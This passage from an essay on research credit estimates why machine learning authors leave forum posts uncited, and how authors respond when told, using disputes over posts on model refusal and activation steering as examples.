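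Even so, it is more likely than not that the author wasn't trying to look original. The update also doesn't help separate that motive from oversight. Forum readers are equally common under both explanations, so the odds between them don't change. A reader who started at 2% for the wish to look original and 18% for oversight would end at 6% and 52%. Someone who was already suspicious will become more so without learning anything about the author's honesty.

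The result also depends on how well known the post is. If 15% rather than 5% of the authors who hadn't heard of an obscure post were forum readers, ignorance would again be the most likely cause, at 37%.

### What authors do when told

The refusal post has the clearest record of a correction. The group published it on 27 April 2024 and had added the related-work section by 29 April. The group also deleted a section telling readers how to cite the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up.

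Turner and colleagues' post on activation steering improved in a similar way. The reader who had sided with Hendrycks spent about an hour explaining why the post still seemed to claim too much. He saw steering by activations or by weights, in language or in vision, as variations on one idea, so he thought the post shouldn't have called its method a new way of interacting with language models. Turner's group thanked him and said they expected his comment to improve the post and the coming paper. The preprint sorts earlier work by type of intervention, which is close to what he had asked for.

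Both corrections were to forum posts that had given too little credit to papers or preprints. It is hard to find clear public cases of a machine learning paper adding a citation to a forum post in a later version, or of authors refusing to add one. Most people would request a citation by email, and authors can add one in a new arXiv version without announcing it, so the shortage of public cases doesn't show that authors ignore such requests. A researcher could find some of these additions by comparing the first and last reference lists of papers with a known forum antecedent.

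But the critics in these two disputes have said publicly when a forum post should not count. In 2023 Hendrycks said that outside conferences, researchers usually date an idea from the first standard-length paper on arXiv. He warned that otherwise everyone would rush out snippets before doing careful science. In the 2024 thread the critics went further and argued that people who don't discuss related work in their posts shouldn't expect others to treat those posts as related work. They feared that people would post daily research notes to stake claims.

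This view is close to the reviewed-work rule, except that an arXiv preprint counts even if nobody has refereed it, while a post doesn't count because it is short, informal or careless about its predecessors. Anyone who holds this view might well omit a forum antecedent on principle. The group partly accepted the bargain when it deleted the section on how to cite the refusal post, because it gave up its claim to a citation along with the duty to survey the literature. Even under that bargain, authors who took an idea from a post still owe its writer credit, however poorly the post cited its own sources.

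When someone points out an uncited forum post, an author's refusal to cite it is more informative than a prompt correction. A prompt correction fits ignorance, a failed search or oversight, but an author who had hidden the post could also concede at once, since there is little to lose by adding a reference after the omission is public. Authors who hadn't heard of the post have no reason to refuse unless they think it doesn't anticipate their work, and in that case the dispute is about how similar the post and the paper are.

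### Who complains, and about what

Most of these cases are known because somebody complained, usually someone who had a stake in the credit and was willing to argue in public. Hendrycks fits that description, and his group's 2024 comment on the refusal post quickly fell to a score of −18. In the earlier dispute, another researcher said that nearly everyone with the expertise to raise such points had given up, largely because of the reception they got. Forum posts therefore probably omit published work more often than the complaints suggest. But pseudonymous forum writers may be just as reluctant to challenge a professor's paper, so the number of complaints on each side is a poor guide to the ratio between the two kinds of omission.

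Another weakness of the worked example is that it gives every omission exactly one cause. Real causes affect each other, as when dislike of the forums leads to ignorance of them. An author may also have two reasons that are each sufficient, such as never having heard of a post and believing that posts don't count. Telling that author about the post or changing their mind about posts would not produce a citation unless both happened.

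Once an author has replied to an email linking to the forum post, ignorance can no longer explain leaving it uncited, so the reply can reveal other reasons. Someone could send the same neutral message about fifty papers with known forum antecedents and record which authors revised their papers, which declined, and what reasons they gave. Authors who never answered would still be a problem, because a full inbox could account for their silence as well as any of the five explanations could.
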